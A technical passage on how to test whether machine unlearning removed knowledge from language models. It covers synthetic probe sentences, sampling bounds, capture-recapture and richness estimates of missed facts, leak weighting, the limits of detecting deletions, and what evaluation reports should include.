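One way to look for missed knowledge is to write new sentences that a model could have learned from the forget set but that aren't in it. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) automated this in *The Erasure Illusion*. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set, then generated sentences and repeatedly reworded them, favouring words that the copy found likely while pushing each sentence's embedding (here, an average of the model's last-layer activations) away from those of the forget set.

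A sentence stays in the new set only if fine-tuning on the forget set raised its probability more than it raised that of at least a quarter of the forget-set sentences. It must also be fluent and at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest forget-set sentences as those sentences typically are from one another. About 100 such sentences are enough.

The researchers used a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and WMDP's biology documents as forget sets. They applied NPO and RMU to three models and scored the results with seven common measures, including the probability of the text, resistance to adversarial prompts and a form of relearning. For each of the 126 combinations, they compared the average scores on the two sets of sentences:

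$$d = \frac{\text{mean score on new sentences} - \text{mean score on forget set}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

A positive $d$ means the measure detects more surviving knowledge in the new sentences, so testing only the forget set overstates unlearning success. Jia and colleagues call a measure inconsistent if $d$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which happened in 77 combinations (61.1%). The table separates the positive and negative cases.

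| Forget set | Combinations | Forget set alone overstates success | Forget set alone understates success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy novel | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 42 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 126 | 68 | 9 |

The standard measures therefore overstated success in 54% of the combinations. When Llama-3-8B unlearned the novel with NPO, all seven measures overstated success, by 0.90 to 2.16 standard deviations. The results were more mixed for WMDP's biology documents, the only material the models had learned in pretraining. The researchers had taught them the novel and the comments by fine-tuning.

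Some of the gap might appear even after perfect unlearning, because the new sentences are partly the model's own writing, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own writing whatever it has learned. A reference model would show how much this matters. Jia and colleagues left out measures that need one because retraining takes so much compute, but for the novel they could have made one with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of the model without the novel. The gap also depended on how far the new sentences were required to be from the forget set. When the required distance was 1 times the typical distance instead of 1.5, most differences were below 1 and some were near zero.

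The method is intended to refute a measure, which takes only one counterexample, not to prove that a measure works. The sentences aren't a representative sample, so the 54% is not an estimate of the share of facts that survive unlearning. The method also needs a forget set, and is unlikely to produce a fact unrelated to anything in it.

### What a clean random sample can rule out

A random sample can be used to estimate how many facts the test missed. Unless a source is cited, the calculations from here through the discussion of weighting use invented numbers for illustration.

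Suppose a model knew 10,000 facts in a domain before unlearning. A tester picks 300 of them at random and finds no leaks, meaning that the model reveals none of the 300. If a share $p$ of the whole domain still leaks, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

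The model could therefore still leak up to about 1% of the domain, or about 100 facts. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 facts.

If a question exposes a recoverable fact only 30% of the time, the limit from the same clean result rises to 3.3%, or about 330 facts. The limit is also higher for any subgroup. If only 30 of the 300 facts are rare, up to 9.5% of the rare facts could still leak. Including facts the model never knew also raises the limit. If it knew only 100 of the 300, the limit for known facts is about 3%.

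Picking facts at random requires a complete list of them, and a tester who had that list wouldn't have missed any. Testers can't sample the rare facts at random either, because those are the hardest to list.

A tester can make a partial estimate by picking passages at random from a collection of documents, writing down every fact in them and testing those facts. A fact that appears in 20 passages is about 20 times as likely to turn up as one that appears in a single passage, so it should count for a twentieth as much. The result applies only to facts in that collection, not to others the model learned elsewhere.

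### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. The same method works for facts. Suppose a tester extracts 600 facts from documents and gets 400 by questioning the model, and 240 facts are on both lists. The second list contains 40% of the first. If it also contains 40% of all the other facts, the total is

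$$N = \frac{600 \times 400}{240} = 1{,}000$$

The two lists contain 760 different facts, and an estimated 240 more are on neither list, for a total of 1,000. (The number on both lists is also 240, by coincidence.) Allowing only for chance, the estimated total ranges from about 940 to 1,070.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fact more likely to be on the other. In practice, both documents and models favour facts that many people have written about. The next table shows a domain with 2,000 facts that would produce the same two lists.

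| Facts | In the domain | First list | Second list | On both | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely mentioned | 500 | 450 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Rare | 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 15 | 1,215 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 240 | 1,240 |

The tester would again estimate that 240 facts are missing, when the true number is 1,240 and nearly all of them are rare. Separate estimates for the two groups would give the right totals of 500 and 1,500. But an overlap of 15 is so small that, given chance variation, the number of rare facts could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 2,600. Splitting the list into two groups also reduces the bias without removing it, because some rare facts are rarer than others.

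Other errors make the estimate too high. If the model invented 100 of the 400 facts it gave, those 100 can't match anything in the documents. Removing them changes the estimate to $600 \times 300/240 = 750$, with only 90 facts on neither list. Different names for the same entity also raise the estimate by hiding real matches. A tester should merge names, remove inventions and drop facts the model never knew before comparing the lists. After that, the bias towards famous facts is probably the main error left, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

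### What repeated answers can add

A single source can also roughly indicate how much is missing. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample of his vocabulary. From the number of words he used only once or a few times, they estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in those writings.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply this idea to language models. In their main experiment, they ask a model for 20 mathematical theorems 30,000 times and for 50 human diseases 3,000 times. They check the names against reference sources and count how often each one appears. If $n_s$ items appear exactly $s$ times, the simplest estimate of how many new items a second, equally long round would produce is

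$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \dots$$

Their version smooths this formula to predict what 100 times as many further answers would add. Llama-3-70B named 1,777 diseases, and they estimate that it could name 7,564. By that estimate, the answers had revealed only 23% of the diseases it could name.

The individual estimates are unreliable. By these estimates, Mistral-7B could name 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of any kind, which is impossible because the second group includes the first. Li, Xin and colleagues say that models typically express 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but only 14 of the 36 estimates in their main table are in that range, and 21 are higher.

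The method also rejects any answer that isn't in the reference sources, which is a serious limitation for specialised facts. It is still a low-effort way to decide when to stop questioning a model. If many facts have come up only once, the list is probably far from complete.

### Weighting leaks by type of fact

A test can also give a misleading leak rate if its mix of facts differs from the domain's. Suppose a model still leaks 2% of the facts on the forget list and 20% of those that aren't on it. If listed facts make up 90% of the test, the test reports

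$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$$

If unlisted facts make up 80% of the domain, the true rate is

$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 16.4\%$$

The tester can correct this by measuring each group's leak rate separately and weighting it by the group's share of the domain. But the result is imprecise if the test has few unlisted facts. A test of 500 facts has only 50 unlisted ones. Ten leaks among those 50 are compatible with a true rate of 11% to 33% for unlisted facts, which puts the rate for the domain between 9% and 27%. With 250 unlisted facts and the same share of leaks, the range for the domain narrows to 13–21%.

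The weights are uncertain too, because the 80% would have to come from something like a comparison of two lists, which tends to undercount unlisted facts. The unlisted facts in the test must also come from some other list, so they are the ones that were easier to find. Facts on no list might leak at a different rate.

### When the measurements can't detect a deletion

These calculations also assume that a test can distinguish a removed fact from a surviving one. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, checked this assumption in cases where they knew the right answer. They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of aircraft and pets, leaving out one chosen image at a time. A model can't remember an image it has never seen, so if the measurements show no sign of the deletion, the problem is with the measurements.

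Many deletions went undetected when the researchers limited false alarms to 5%. For 7.8% of the chosen images, they could detect the deletion only by looking beyond the 36 dimensions of the model's internal activity that its final layer uses to choose a label. For example, the deletion of a cocker spaniel photograph couldn't be detected in those 36 dimensions but could be in 256. Using 384 or more dimensions pushed false alarms above the limit. The deletion of a bulldog photograph went undetected no matter how many dimensions they used. Each example depends on a single retrained model, so neither shows how often the same deletion would be detected.

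This error makes successful unlearning look like failure, the reverse of missing a leak. Insensitive measurements could cause either error. A tester who misses signs of change may conclude that a removed fact survived, while one who misses signs of the fact itself may conclude that it was removed.

A simpler experiment shows how summarising results can hide a deletion. Luo and colleagues trained small models on combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, leaving one of the 256 combinations, such as a red circle, out of each model's training data. They then drew 1,020 outputs from each model. Counting the combinations revealed all 256 deletions, but counting colours and shapes separately didn't reliably reveal any. A test of unlearning that reports only averages for each subject and each type of question could hide a surviving fact in the same way.

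A test can also mistake partial deletion for complete deletion. For requests to delete two of 16 items, the researchers looked for a linear score that equals 1 when both items are gone and stays as close to 0 as possible otherwise. When they compared each request only with deletions of unrelated pairs, the score could stay below 0.15 for every unrelated pair. When they included cases where only one of the two requested items was gone, even the best possible score reached 0.43 for at least one wrong deletion. A score for a whole manual might therefore suggest that unlearning is complete when only some of the facts are gone, unless the tester has checked the score on models that have lost only some of them.

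The experiments with language models were much smaller. Luo and colleagues trained small sets of added weights on 1,600 fictional facts, such as people's passcodes, and used 50 of the facts as targets. Converting the models' internal activity into a much larger set of features revealed more deletions than the raw activity did. Nobody knows whether the 7.8% found for images is close to the figure for facts learned in pretraining, because measuring it would require retraining a large model without each fact. The general warning that a measurement needs testing on known deletions still applies to language models, but such tests are currently limited to small models and invented facts.

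### What to report

Observed rates need a margin of error, especially when a tester makes a separate claim about each of many facts. Luo and colleagues show this with a test whose true false-alarm rate was 1.8%, well below their 5% limit. After 512 trials per model, the observed rates for all 256 targets met the requirements, but no target passed when the researchers required 95% confidence in all the rates at once. It took 4,096 trials per model for all 256 to meet that standard.

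A single score leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a result. Giving the leak rate for each group of facts also lets readers recalculate the total for a domain with a different mix of facts. The table shows what a report on Hestrel's pumps might include, using the 2,000-fact example above.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the domain | Facts about Hestrel's pumps that aren't in its public catalogues |
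| Sources of the facts | 600 from service manuals and 400 from questioning the model, with 240 on both lists |
| Facts by rarity | 475 widely mentioned and 285 rare, with the counting rule and a leak rate for each group |
| Check of prior knowledge | At least one right answer in 15 attempts before unlearning; 5% of questions about invented pumps also passed |
| Forms of question | Direct, reworded, reversed and indirect, with any leak counted as a failure |
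| Access to the model | Prompts and answer probabilities but no fine-tuning, so no claim about what the weights still store |
| Uncertainty | A 95% range for each leak rate, and an estimated 700 to 2,300 rare facts that nobody tested |
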